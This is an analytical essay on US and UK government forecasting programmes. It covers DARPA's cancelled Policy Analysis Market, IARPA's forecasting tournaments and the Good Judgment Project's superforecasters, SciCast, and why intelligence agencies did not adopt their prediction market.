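Many critics thought it wrong for anyone to profit from killing. Looney lists terms they used, including "ghoulish" and "betting on death". Defenders replied that most contracts would have concerned matters such as economic growth, and none would have concerned particular attacks. This only partly answers the objection, because the planned markets included US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. Anyone who bet on a high figure would have gained if more people were hurt. Traders in oil and shares also profit from wars, and the critics' best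 reason for considering this market worse was probably that the government itself would have run the betting. US law has since allowed regulators to ban event contracts on terrorism, assassination and war.

A more practical worry was that someone might bet on an attack and then carry it out. Hanson told Nextgov that the site would not have accepted bets over $100, and he later said the limit was even lower. Nobody would organise an attack for winnings of that size. A terrorist could make far more in ordinary financial markets, since, as Looney points out, US share prices fell by 4.9% after the attacks of September 2001. This reply works well for the market as the team designed it, but less well for a larger market with higher limits. The team would eventually have needed higher limits to make serious research worthwhile for traders.

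The same limits reduced the danger that a hostile government would buy contracts to manipulate prices and mislead American officials. Hanson and Oprea (2004) argue in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can even make the price more accurate than it would be without him. In their model, one trader wants to push the price towards a target that the others do not know. He is willing to lose money, so the others have more to gain by finding out the truth and betting against him. But this requires other traders with enough knowledge and money to respond, and a market with 100 testers, each betting a few tens of dollars, might not have had any on a given question.

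Tether's other question was about forecasts that defeat themselves. If the authorities respond whenever an attack contract reaches 40 cents, and their response cuts the chance of an attack to 5%, traders who know this will never pay 40 cents for a contract that will then be worth 5 cents. The price stays low and the authorities get no warning. Looney replies that officials could not easily change most of the things the market covered, such as a country's growth rate. Where they could, traders could bet on what would happen with and without a particular government action. He concedes that the market would have worked best on subjects of general interest and less well on the immediate threats that DARPA had emphasised to Congress.

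Some critics doubted that the government would pay out on a disaster, because no politician would have wanted to justify paying someone who had correctly predicted the attacks of September 2001. Looney answers that DARPA would have had a strong reason to pay, since nobody would trade again if it refused. But the events of July 2003 showed that the decision might not have been up to DARPA.

Looney was more sympathetic to doubts about whether market prices are informative, and compared two space shuttle disasters. After the Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly sold shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, months before an official inquiry identified it. After the loss of the Columbia in 2003, they sold shares in Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned Thiokol, and the price fell by about 11.7%. But attention soon turned to foam on the fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin,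 whose shares had fallen by only about 3%. Investors may have just remembered the earlier accident. These were large markets full of professionals, and the Policy Analysis Market would have been tiny. Two cases can't settle how accurate it would have been, but Looney seems right that DARPA oversold the theory.

The team itself worried about attracting enough traders. The automated market maker let people trade without waiting for a partner, but the market still needed participants who knew something about Syrian politics and would spend an evening on it for the chance of winning $20.

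A commenter called dsquared criticised the project's readiness most sharply, in a discussion on the economics website Econlib (2005). The public site had consisted of five simple pages. He could find nothing on who would hold traders' deposits, how the authorities would tax their winnings, who was eligible to join, how a trader could dispute a result or precisely how each contract would be settled. He doubted that the team could arrange all this in five months. Hanson replied that Net Exchange had delivered other markets on time and tested a prototype in the laboratory, and that the team had already made progress on many of these issues. Dsquared answered that the firm's earlier systems were procurement auctions, which do not need most of these arrangements because the participants are known in advance.

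Both could be right about different dates. A trial for 100 people trading with DARPA's money would have needed few of those arrangements, so it could plausibly have started in September. It seems much less certain that a real-money market could have opened to the public four months later.

### Did better-informed journalists like the project more?

Hanson later tried to measure whether hostility to the market came from ignorance. In a working paper that Econlib describes, independent raters read 396 media items and scored each on a seven-point scale for how favourably it portrayed the project. Hanson compared the scores with six signs that the writer might be well informed: the item mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, appeared longer after the controversy broke, was longer, was news rather than opinion, ran in a more prestigious publication, and ran in a publication that came out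 less often, such as a monthly rather than a daily. All six were associated with more favourable coverage. Hanson concluded that the informed press had favoured the market and that policy had followed the uninformed view.

Another commenter on Econlib, Bob Knaus, suggested instead that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. This could explain the effect of time and perhaps those of length and frequency, since long articles in monthly magazines tend to appear late. It less easily explains why more prestigious publications were kinder. Not every defence took long to write, either. According to Hanson's list of coverage, the *New York Times* printed "A Good Idea With Bad Press", by the economist Hal Varian, on 31 July, three days after the press conference.

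Some of the six signs have other problems. A journalist who mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge of the market may have been passing on the team's side of the story, since most such people were working on it. News articles are also usually more neutral than editorials, regardless of how much the writer knows. Hanson had designed the market himself, which is a reason for caution about his choice of signs, though independent raters scored the articles. The study gives some support to the view that people liked the project more as they learned about it, but it is weak evidence that the project was a good idea.

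### Would it have survived without the outcry?

The trial would probably have started if the senators had not held their press conference. Net Exchange still had $250,000, about a third of its second-phase contract. Its testers were due to begin on 1 September, before Congress settled the budget late that month.

Whether FutureMAP would have survived without the controversy depends on what Congress would have done in September. One reason to expect it to die anyway is that the Senate had already voted to remove its funding. CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program* reports that the ban on surveillance research had the backing of Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on the Senate's budget-writing committee, and the tacit approval of its Republican chairman, Ted Stevens. With that much support, the ban had a good chance of reaching the final bill. The scandal may have improved that chance. Government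 Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reports Wyden as saying that discovering the market had given him an added incentive to keep pressing.

But the final agreement spared some programmes in Poindexter's office. In the Congressional Record (2003), the negotiators list programmes that could continue elsewhere in DARPA because they did not count as part of the surveillance system. These included disease monitoring, automatic translation and two wargaming programmes. DARPA's May report had grouped both wargaming programmes with FutureMAP, as tools to help analysts and decision-makers. One of them, Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment, built models to predict when particular terrorist groups would attack. InternetNews' *Congress Kills TIA Program* reports that the other, Rapid Analytical Wargaming, received the full $7.5 million that DARPA had requested.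 So Congress was willing to pay for predictions about terrorism, as long as they did not involve searching Americans' records.

FutureMAP did not involve that either, and without the outcry its supporters could have argued for including it on the list. But it was a smaller programme with fewer supporters, and the fourth member of its group, a collaboration tool called Genoa II, was not on the list. Without the outcry, FutureMAP's chances of getting through September would perhaps have been about even. The outcry ended those chances and stopped an experiment that was a month from producing its first data.

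Even if the market had survived the budget, it would have needed another agency to take it over in order to last, because DARPA develops prototypes and expects other agencies to adopt those that work. DARPA's report named the CIA and the Center for Army Analysis as interested parties, but DARPA planned no tests with military intelligence analysts until fiscal year 2005, and Hanson's account suggests that nobody was strongly interested. The new agency would have had to start paying for the market makers' losses and for judges to resolve the contracts by 2008, when the programme was due to end. Looney thought a market inside the government, open only to officials and perhaps a few invited outsiders, would be a more acceptable successor. The intelligence agencies opened one on their classified network seven years after the cancellation.

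## What did the IARPA forecasting tournaments pay for, and what did they find?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) invited proposals for a four-year forecasting contest on 30 June 2010, seven years after DARPA cancelled the Policy Analysis Market. IARPA, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, hires outside teams to do its research. The contest drew thousands of volunteers, led to the term "superforecaster" and produced much of the best evidence on how to forecast world events. But IARPA was paying to test forecasting methods, and its contracts had an end date from the start.

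### How an IARPA programme works

IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), describes a model in which the agency hires several teams to work on the same problem and measures them all in the same way. Each contract ran for 12 months and could be extended three times, by 12 months each time. Before each extension, IARPA could drop any team, and it warned that it would not keep those offering "only minor enhancements". The schedule ends in month 48 with "technical and programmatic closeout".

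The yearly targets compared each team's combined forecast with the plain average of forecasts from a separate crowd recruited by government testers. A team had to beat that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. If the government's crowd had a Brier score of 0.40, for example, a team would need a score of 0.32 or lower in the first year and 0.20 or lower in the third.

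Other targets covered how well people understood the forecasts. In the second year, test users had to average 85% on a quiz about the software's output, rising to 95% in the third. Testers would also ask the users whether the software seemed useful, but no target required any office to use a forecast in a decision.

IARPA wanted methods that would work on its own analysts, so it set some unusual rules. Each team had to recruit volunteers who resembled analysts in education and interests. Teams could pay volunteers a small flat sum for their time but could not pay them for accuracy. The call suggests rewarding accuracy with certificates, medals and pins. In the fourth year, IARPA planned to test the teams' software on real analysts. It would not pay to turn the software into a commercial product and expected companies or investors to cover that cost.

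### The contest and its price

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, worked under a contract with Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania. Its rivals included researchers at the University of Michigan and MIT.

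All the teams forecast the same questions, which IARPA chose. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 85 questions closed in the first season and 114 in the second. They stayed open for 102 days on average, though one closed after two days and another after 418. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

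The scoring rule averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, points out that this could reward people for exaggerating. Suppose a question is due to stay open for 100 days, and a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event will happen on day 10 and no chance on any other day. Her first day's forecast makes up a tenth of her score if the event happens, because the question then closes early, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. She therefore gets her best expected score by saying 53% on the first day, although she believes 10%. This is an extreme case, but the same incentive applied to any question that an event could close early.

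No public total for ACE's cost seems to exist. In its call for proposals, IARPA said only that the amount would depend on the quality of the proposals and the available funds. The Good Judgment Project paid volunteers who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, with a $100 bonus for returning. If all 2,246 people who started the first season had qualified, their payments would have totalled about $337,000. The research staff and software probably cost much more. One of the three teams in a later IARPA forecasting programme had a $14.5 million contract, so ACE could plausibly have cost tens of millions of dollars, but this is a guess.

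### What the Good Judgment Project did

The project entered the contest and ran experiments inside it. It recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required participants to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and 64% had some postgraduate training. The project then randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and ways of working.

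One group received about 45 minutes of online training in probability, which taught them to start with how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates if they had them, and watch for overconfidence. Another group learned to imagine a wider range of possible futures and lay them out as decision trees. Both courses improved accuracy, but the probability course worked better, so the project kept only that one for the second season. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that training of under an hour improved accuracy by between 6% and 11% in each of the four years.

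The project also varied how much forecasters knew about each other's views. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see how the crowd's forecasts were spread, and others joined online teams of up to 25 people, who shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. People who could see the crowd's forecasts did better than those who could not, and the teams did better still. The project had trained its teams to disagree constructively, which may have helped them avoid the problems many psychologists would have expected, such as groupthink and members leaving the work to others.

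After the first season, the project picked the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. They pulled further ahead in the second season, when their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had mostly been lucky. The table gives average scores in that second season for questions open at least a month, on Brier's doubled scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.50.

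| Group in the second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by 8%, and working in a team without training lowered it by 18%. The superforecasters' error was a further 32% below that of the trained teams. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. That is probably the most valuable result in the table for anyone who has to decide early.

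The reasons the elite teams did so well are less clear. They worked much harder than everyone else. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 volunteers, who were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The better forecasters among them tended to score higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness.

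But ability cannot fully explain the superforecasters' success. The project compared them with people who had just missed the cut, in the top 3% to 5%. Both groups did much better than average in the first season, and the gap between them widened over the next two. Being on an elite team therefore seems to have helped, either through better colleagues or through the flattering title. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, acknowledge that they had not tested how ordinary forecasters would do if called "super", or how superforecasters would do without the label.

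The last step was the formula that dropped old forecasts, gave good forecasters more weight and pushed the average away from 50%. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that pushing the average away from 50% improved accuracy by 35% over a plain average. They estimate that better recruitment, training, and teams or markets each added roughly 10%. The largest gain therefore came from arithmetic that costs almost nothing to run once a team has enough past forecasts to fit the formula.

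The project also ran prediction markets of two designs, one where traders bought from and sold to each other and one where they traded with an automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two using more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, and found the design with the market maker more accurate. This fits the argument that a market with few traders needs a sponsor to take the other side of their trades.

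Even the best methods failed on some questions. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without a death. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, about what someone would get by saying 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. One surprise like this is weak evidence about the methods, so IARPA needed hundreds of questions to compare them.

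### How large was the victory?

The Good Judgment Project won easily. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best forecasts beat the control group's average by 60% and the other teams by 40%, and that the superforecasters' average forecast in the second year was already better than IARPA's goal for the fourth. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner put its lead over the control group at 60% in the first year and 78% in the second (quoted in Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, 2016).

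These percentages are less precise than they look because the sources describe the control group differently. In its call, IARPA promised a separate crowd recruited by the government. Tetlock and colleagues describe people randomly assigned to work alone without training, which sounds like a group in the project's own experiment. Readers in an online discussion headed *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* struggled to work out how many control groups there were and could not find the teams' yearly Brier scores.

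If the gains from training, teams and the formula multiply, the error would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 53% of the control group's, a 47% improvement. The elite teams could plausibly account for much of the remaining gap to 60%, so the reported lead is believable. This is only a rough check, because the 10% and 35% figures come from different comparisons and don't strictly combine this way.

### Did the volunteers beat intelligence analysts?

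The published evidence does not quite support the project's best-known result, that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports.

The claim first appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013, which cited an unnamed participant in the project. People usually support it with a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and three colleagues. They compared the project's forecasts with prices on the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market, using 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment Inc., point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he may have relied on figures from the previous season.

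The winning method in Goldstein's study combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, giving more weight to forecasters with good records. The study did not test superforecasters separately. The researchers picked this method after seeing the results, which would normally make it look more accurate than it is. They said that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice probably made little difference.

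A more serious problem is that the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. The project polled its volunteers and combined their answers with a finely tuned formula, while the analysts used a market with apparently little trading. Arb found that the volunteers' market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The volunteers' advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from the formula. The scoring may have helped too, since the project rewarded its poll forecasters under the daily averaging rule, while the analysts were trading for profit.

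The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own subjects. A commenter on Arb's review noted that analysts could choose any question on the market, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether amateurs can beat experts.

It is still impressive that volunteers reading newspapers matched a market of professionals with access to secrets, and beat it easily once their forecasts were combined with a better formula. But the result also suggests that the agencies might have gained a lot by applying that formula to their own analysts' forecasts, without recruiting anyone from outside, which is not the lesson usually drawn from it.

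People kept repeating the stronger claim. When Open Philanthropy explained a $500,000 grant to Tetlock in March 2016, it wrote that his team had "easily outperformed" analysts with classified data.

### Did training and teams really help?

In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the tournament data a decade after the original experiments. Forecasters had chosen which questions to answer and when, so someone could get a good score by picking easy questions and waiting until the answer was nearly clear. Hauenstein and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing that tries to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they attempt. After accounting for question choice and timing, they found that the effects of training and teams on ability shrank, mostly disappeared or, in some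 cases, reversed.

Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that knowing which questions to take on, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions during the same period.

The original paper had already addressed part of the objection. The researchers adjusted each score for the question's difficulty, and the benefits of training and teams survived when they controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. But people in teams answered fewer questions than people working alone, so they may have been choosier. Because the project assigned people at random, there is good reason to think that training and teams improved scores under the tournament's rules, and the dispute is mainly about how they did so.

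An agency that assigns questions to its staff gets no benefit from their skill at avoiding hard ones, so training might improve its forecasts less than it did in the tournament, or not at all.

Choosing easy questions is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' results, since they answered an average of 95 questions in a season when 114 closed. But Hauenstein and colleagues found that differences in strategy also helped to distinguish them from other forecasters, and constant updating was certainly a large part of what they did. The criticism does not apply to the project's victory over the other teams, because every team had to submit a combined forecast on every question.

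### The George Mason team

George Mason University entered the contest with DAGGRE, a prediction market on world events that preceded SciCast. In *Announcing*, Hanson writes that DAGGRE finally let people bet on combinations of events, using technology he had been unable to show nine years earlier, when DARPA cancelled the Policy Analysis Market.

The difficulty had always been the number of combinations. For ten yes-or-no questions, a program that allows for every connection must keep track of 1,023 probabilities. DAGGRE avoided this by assuming that most questions affect each other only through a few others. Suppose the ten questions form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before. The program then needs one probability for the first question and two for each of the other nine (one if the previous event happens and one if it doesn't), which makes 19. Traders can still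 bet on how the first event would affect the tenth, because the program can calculate the effect by following the chain. The method becomes slower as the connections between questions grow more complicated.

DAGGRE lost to the Good Judgment Project, which was between 35% and 72% more accurate than its four rivals, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. IARPA still kept the George Mason team on and moved it from world events to science and technology under a new programme. IARPA wanted to know whether it could generate forecasting questions automatically from patents and scientific papers, and whether a crowd of more than 10,000 scientists and engineers could help write and resolve them.

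The new market, SciCast, opened to the public around the start of 2014. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) calls it the largest of its kind in the world. SciCast had formal partnerships with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineers' association IEEE, and a thousand people had registered before the launch. The partnerships brought in readers and expert questions. IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* describes a joint tournament in which six articles in the magazine's online predictions issue ended with links to SciCast questions on subjects such as solar power, drones and smart cars.

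SciCast attracted as many people as IARPA had planned, but fell far short of its target number of questions. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* says independent testers found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. The 40% figure is the best result, and the average may have been much lower.

Science questions were also a poor fit for a short programme, because a market on new technology may need five or ten years to produce the track record that a market on elections can produce within a year. At SciCast's launch, the odds on the site were slightly better than even that Amazon would deliver packages commercially by drone before the end of 2017. The programme was due to end in June 2015, two and a half years before that deadline.

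When the IARPA money ran out in 2015, the team paused the market, and the sponsor it expected did not arrive. Hanson told a reader of his blog that SciCast cost much more than another site would need to because it was a research project trying out new technology. A sponsor could perhaps have kept a simpler version going for less. But the partners could get some of what they wanted, such as an entertaining feature for readers, without paying for a permanent market.

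### Adding machines

IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether people forecast better with help from statistical models. IARPA hired three teams in 2017, led by the University of Southern California, HRL Laboratories and Raytheon BBN. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA hybrid forecasting* reports that BBN's contract was worth $14.5 million.

Each team built a website where volunteers could see and adjust computer-generated forecasts, and the organisers compared the results with those of a control group without this help. IARPA also wanted more forecasts from the same effort. Dawson quotes a member of the Southern California team as saying the system had to handle at least 500 questions a year by the end. In one round, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on that team's site, and the combined system was more accurate than the human-only group. The models were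 most useful on questions with a long series of past data, such as prices.

Alongside this programme, IARPA ran the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, an open competition with cash prizes. HeroX, the company that hosted it, says entrants forecast largely the same questions as the programme's teams. IARPA could therefore compare outsiders, paid only if they won, with teams on multi-million-dollar contracts.

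### What outlived the contracts

The most durable product was the data. The Good Judgment Project kept its records private during the tournament so that its researchers could publish first, but anyone can now download them from Harvard University's online archive. Researchers can still use them to test new formulas or challenge the project's conclusions, at no further cost to IARPA.

The tournaments' methods also lasted, including some from the losing teams. Tetlock and colleagues credit their rivals with a way to spot forecasters who copy others instead of adding information, and with showing that correcting people's typical overconfidence before averaging their forecasts helps. Anyone running a prediction poll can use these ideas without buying the original software.

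The trained forecasters were harder to keep than the data, because people stop taking part if nobody writes new questions, records their scores or gives them a reason to log in. By the time the contracts ended in 2015, the Good Judgment Project had spent four years finding some of the most accurate forecasters in the world, and its organisers set up a company, Good Judgment Inc., to find them paying clients.

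## Why did US intelligence agencies not adopt the forecasting tools they had paid for?

While IARPA's contractors tested volunteers over the open internet, officials with secret clearances were forecasting world events on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. The market ran from 2010 to 2020 and attracted thousands of users, but analysts rarely cited it in their reports, and no agency was willing to run it after its research phase ended.

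### A market without an owner

IARPA launched the market with the office for Analytic Integrity and Standards, which oversees the quality of analysis for the Director of National Intelligence. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists the market as open to government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. Participants traded in points, because betting money on events they had secret information about could have created conflicts of interest.

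By early 2018, about 4,300 people had made 190,000 forecasts on the prediction market. Only several hundred took part regularly, so a small core probably did most of the trading. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its whole life, which is at least 9,500 forecasts per citation. The same official noted that the rules for documenting sources made the market's output hard to cite, so some analysts may have used it without citing it. Of the winning methods from IARPA's tournament, the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of a finished report that used a prediction poll.

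IARPA pays for research, so each successful project needs a transition partner, an agency that takes over the tool and its running costs. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the US intelligence agencies, took on the prediction market for a time and then handed it back. According to one interviewee, IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their job of developing new methods. The funding expired in 2020.

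Each decision made sense for the organisation that took it, but as another interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". IARPA would have had to spend research money on upkeep, and the Council would have had to pay people to write and resolve questions that would benefit every other agency on the network.

Ciocca and colleagues think that politics had little to do with the failure of such programmes. They mainly blame the "valley of death", defence officials' term for the gap between research and regular use. An agency that might buy a new tool wants it more fully developed than the research agency is willing to pay for. Their list of US forecasting projects fits this explanation. All 12 of the listed projects that DARPA or IARPA started between 2003 and 2018 had ended by 2021. The CIA's Political Instability Task Force, which has made statistical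 forecasts since 1994, was still running in 2022. The CIA is an operating agency with a use for such forecasts, so the task force never had to cross the gap. But its product is also different, because it is based on historical data instead of a crowd, and we can't tell from one surviving project which difference mattered.

### Was the market more accurate than the reports?

Analysts would have had good reason to ignore the market if its forecasts were no more accurate than those in their own reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) is the main test of this. IARPA, which had helped launch the market, funded the study.

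Intelligence reports rarely state probabilities as numbers. Analysts might write that they have "moderate confidence" that a country will be at more risk of violence, and that they "cannot rule out" a clash between two groups. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014 and posted matching questions on the prediction market. Seventy-one of the questions had precise resolution rules, and 28 stayed closer to the reports' wording. They then asked five experienced analysts who did not use the market to read the reports and estimate the probability implied for each forecast. They compared each estimate with the market's price on the same day.

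On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.30, and the probabilities implied by the reports missed by 0.42. The market had newer information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers updated their interpretation of each report to allow for later news, the reports' average error fell only to 0.39. If newer information explained the market's lead, the lead should also have grown with the delay. Instead, it shrank from 0.17 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.02 for delays of over 50 days. This second check is less convincing, because the questions with long delays may have differed in other ways.

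Neither the market nor the reports did very well. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, far fewer than either implied. Of the 15 events that the market put at roughly 70%, four happened. Someone who gave every event an 18% chance would also have averaged a gap of 0.30. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, and the questions seem to have been unusually hard, but the comparison suggests the market won partly because the reports did so badly.

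Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the result. Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, has himself recommended that intelligence agencies try combining forecasts. His objection is to the readers. Each had to state a personal forecast first and then put it aside to judge what the report implied, which he considers psychologically implausible. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.52 (a correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step). He concludes that the study really compared the market with five analysts working alone. When he scored those analysts' own forecasts, they did about as well as the market:

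| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the reader thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later news | 0.238 |
| Reader's own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The probabilities that readers drew from the reports were about as accurate as always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The readers' final views were the most accurate in the table, but their lead over the market could be due to chance.

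Mandel's correlation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a reader thinks a coup is unlikely and a report describes it as unlikely, the reader's own forecast will be close to the probability they infer from the report, even if they interpret the report perfectly. He also found that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. But the five readers had different sets of questions, and one who got mostly hard questions would have scored badly on both their own forecasts and the ones they inferred.

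A report should also arguably be judged by what its readers take from it. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. These readers were professional analysts reading carefully, so a busy official would probably do no better. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the market's probabilities were more accurate than those people could extract from the reports. It doesn't show whether the traders knew more than the people who wrote the reports, who might have given good probabilities if asked.

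Even then, any advantage the market showed might not come from the crowd. Mandel points out that traders chose which questions to answer and when, while managers usually assign or shape the topics of intelligence reports. He proposes a cleaner trial in which analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions as the market, some giving probabilities in the standard phrases of intelligence reports and others in numbers.

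The reports also helped readers. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those the reader's forecast improved. Readers seem to have learned from the facts and reasoning while rejecting the authors' judgment. An agency could easily have applied this lesson without a market, by having analysts read each other's reports and then write down a numerical forecast.

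### Why insiders thought the tools had failed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to ambassador and national security adviser, and the median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. The researchers started with five possible explanations, drawn from earlier studies of new technology, communication about risk, and bureaucracies, and counted the interviewees whose answers fitted each one.

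| Explanation | Interviewees | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Perceived efficacy | 12 (48%) | People do not know, or do not believe, that the forecasts are accurate |
| Ease of use | 2 (8%) | The tools take too much time or effort |
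| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrust a method they cannot follow |

Interviewees said the prediction market threatened the people it was supposed to help. A junior analyst's forecast could count for as much as a senior one's, and participants were scored on their forecasts. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about a record of their mistakes. An analyst who used the market well could expect little reward for taking these risks.

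People who mentioned a lack of interest doubted that the forecasts would change decisions. One complained that the tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Another argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether something has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Supporters of forecasting strongly disagree. One of them is Jason Matheny, who introduced the ACE tournament to bidders at IARPA and later led the research institute RAND. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, he points out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, and reckons that making forecasts about such strategies even one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions.

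Matheny's calculation holds only if the better forecast sometimes changes the decision, as with the port choosing whether to buy flood protection. The interviewee may be right about most decisions and Matheny right about a few very expensive ones. If so, a forecasting service should put much of its effort into finding those few.

Doubts about accuracy sometimes came from ignorance. In one interviewee's experience, most people who received intelligence reports considered the percentages too "squishy" to act on. An analyst who had ignored the market said, "I saw it as people who were bored". Bad timing may partly explain this, since the market opened five years before *Superforecasting* made the methods famous.

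The percentages depend partly on the researchers' interpretation. They mainly asked how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, so they often had to infer the obstacles from the remedies interviewees suggested. Their article also gives two different accounts of how they counted answers. According to the main text, an answer counted towards an explanation if any of the three researchers thought it was related. According to a note, they coded the interviews separately and then argued until they all agreed. The first method would tend to give higher totals.

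The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts in forecasting and asked some of them to suggest colleagues. Everyone in the sample knew about the tools, and was probably less likely than the average analyst to find them confusing. With 25 people, the differences between 15, 14 and 12 mean very little, but the gap between those three counts and the last two is too large to be chance.

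Even so, the study probably understates how much the lack of transparency mattered. One interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasons behind it, and the researchers counted this as a lack of interest. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who the forecasters were. Ciocca and colleagues also advise agencies to publish the forecasters' arguments, but they seem to have used the same 25 interviews, so their report is not independent evidence.

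The remedy interviewees mentioned most was a high-level "champion", someone senior enough to ask for the forecasts and budget for them. One suggested that other offices would want to use the market if its forecasts appeared a few times in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president. Samotin and colleagues conclude that policymakers' lack of interest was the most basic obstacle, because a champion would also give analysts a reason to take part. This is plausible, but it comes from their reasoning and not from the interview counts.

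Relying on a champion is also fragile, since senior officials change jobs every few years. Perhaps for this reason, 60% of interviewees wanted a rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents thought analysts would comply only as a formality. A rule might still have helped, because the agency would have needed somebody to keep producing forecasts for analysts to mention.

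### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched its own internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market lost its funding. The site is a prediction poll rather than a market. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast whether China would invade Taiwan, how far Arctic sea ice would shrink or how far covid rates would fall. They forecast anonymously, can upvote each other's comments and can attend seminars on the topics, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Their only reward is a place in the rankings.

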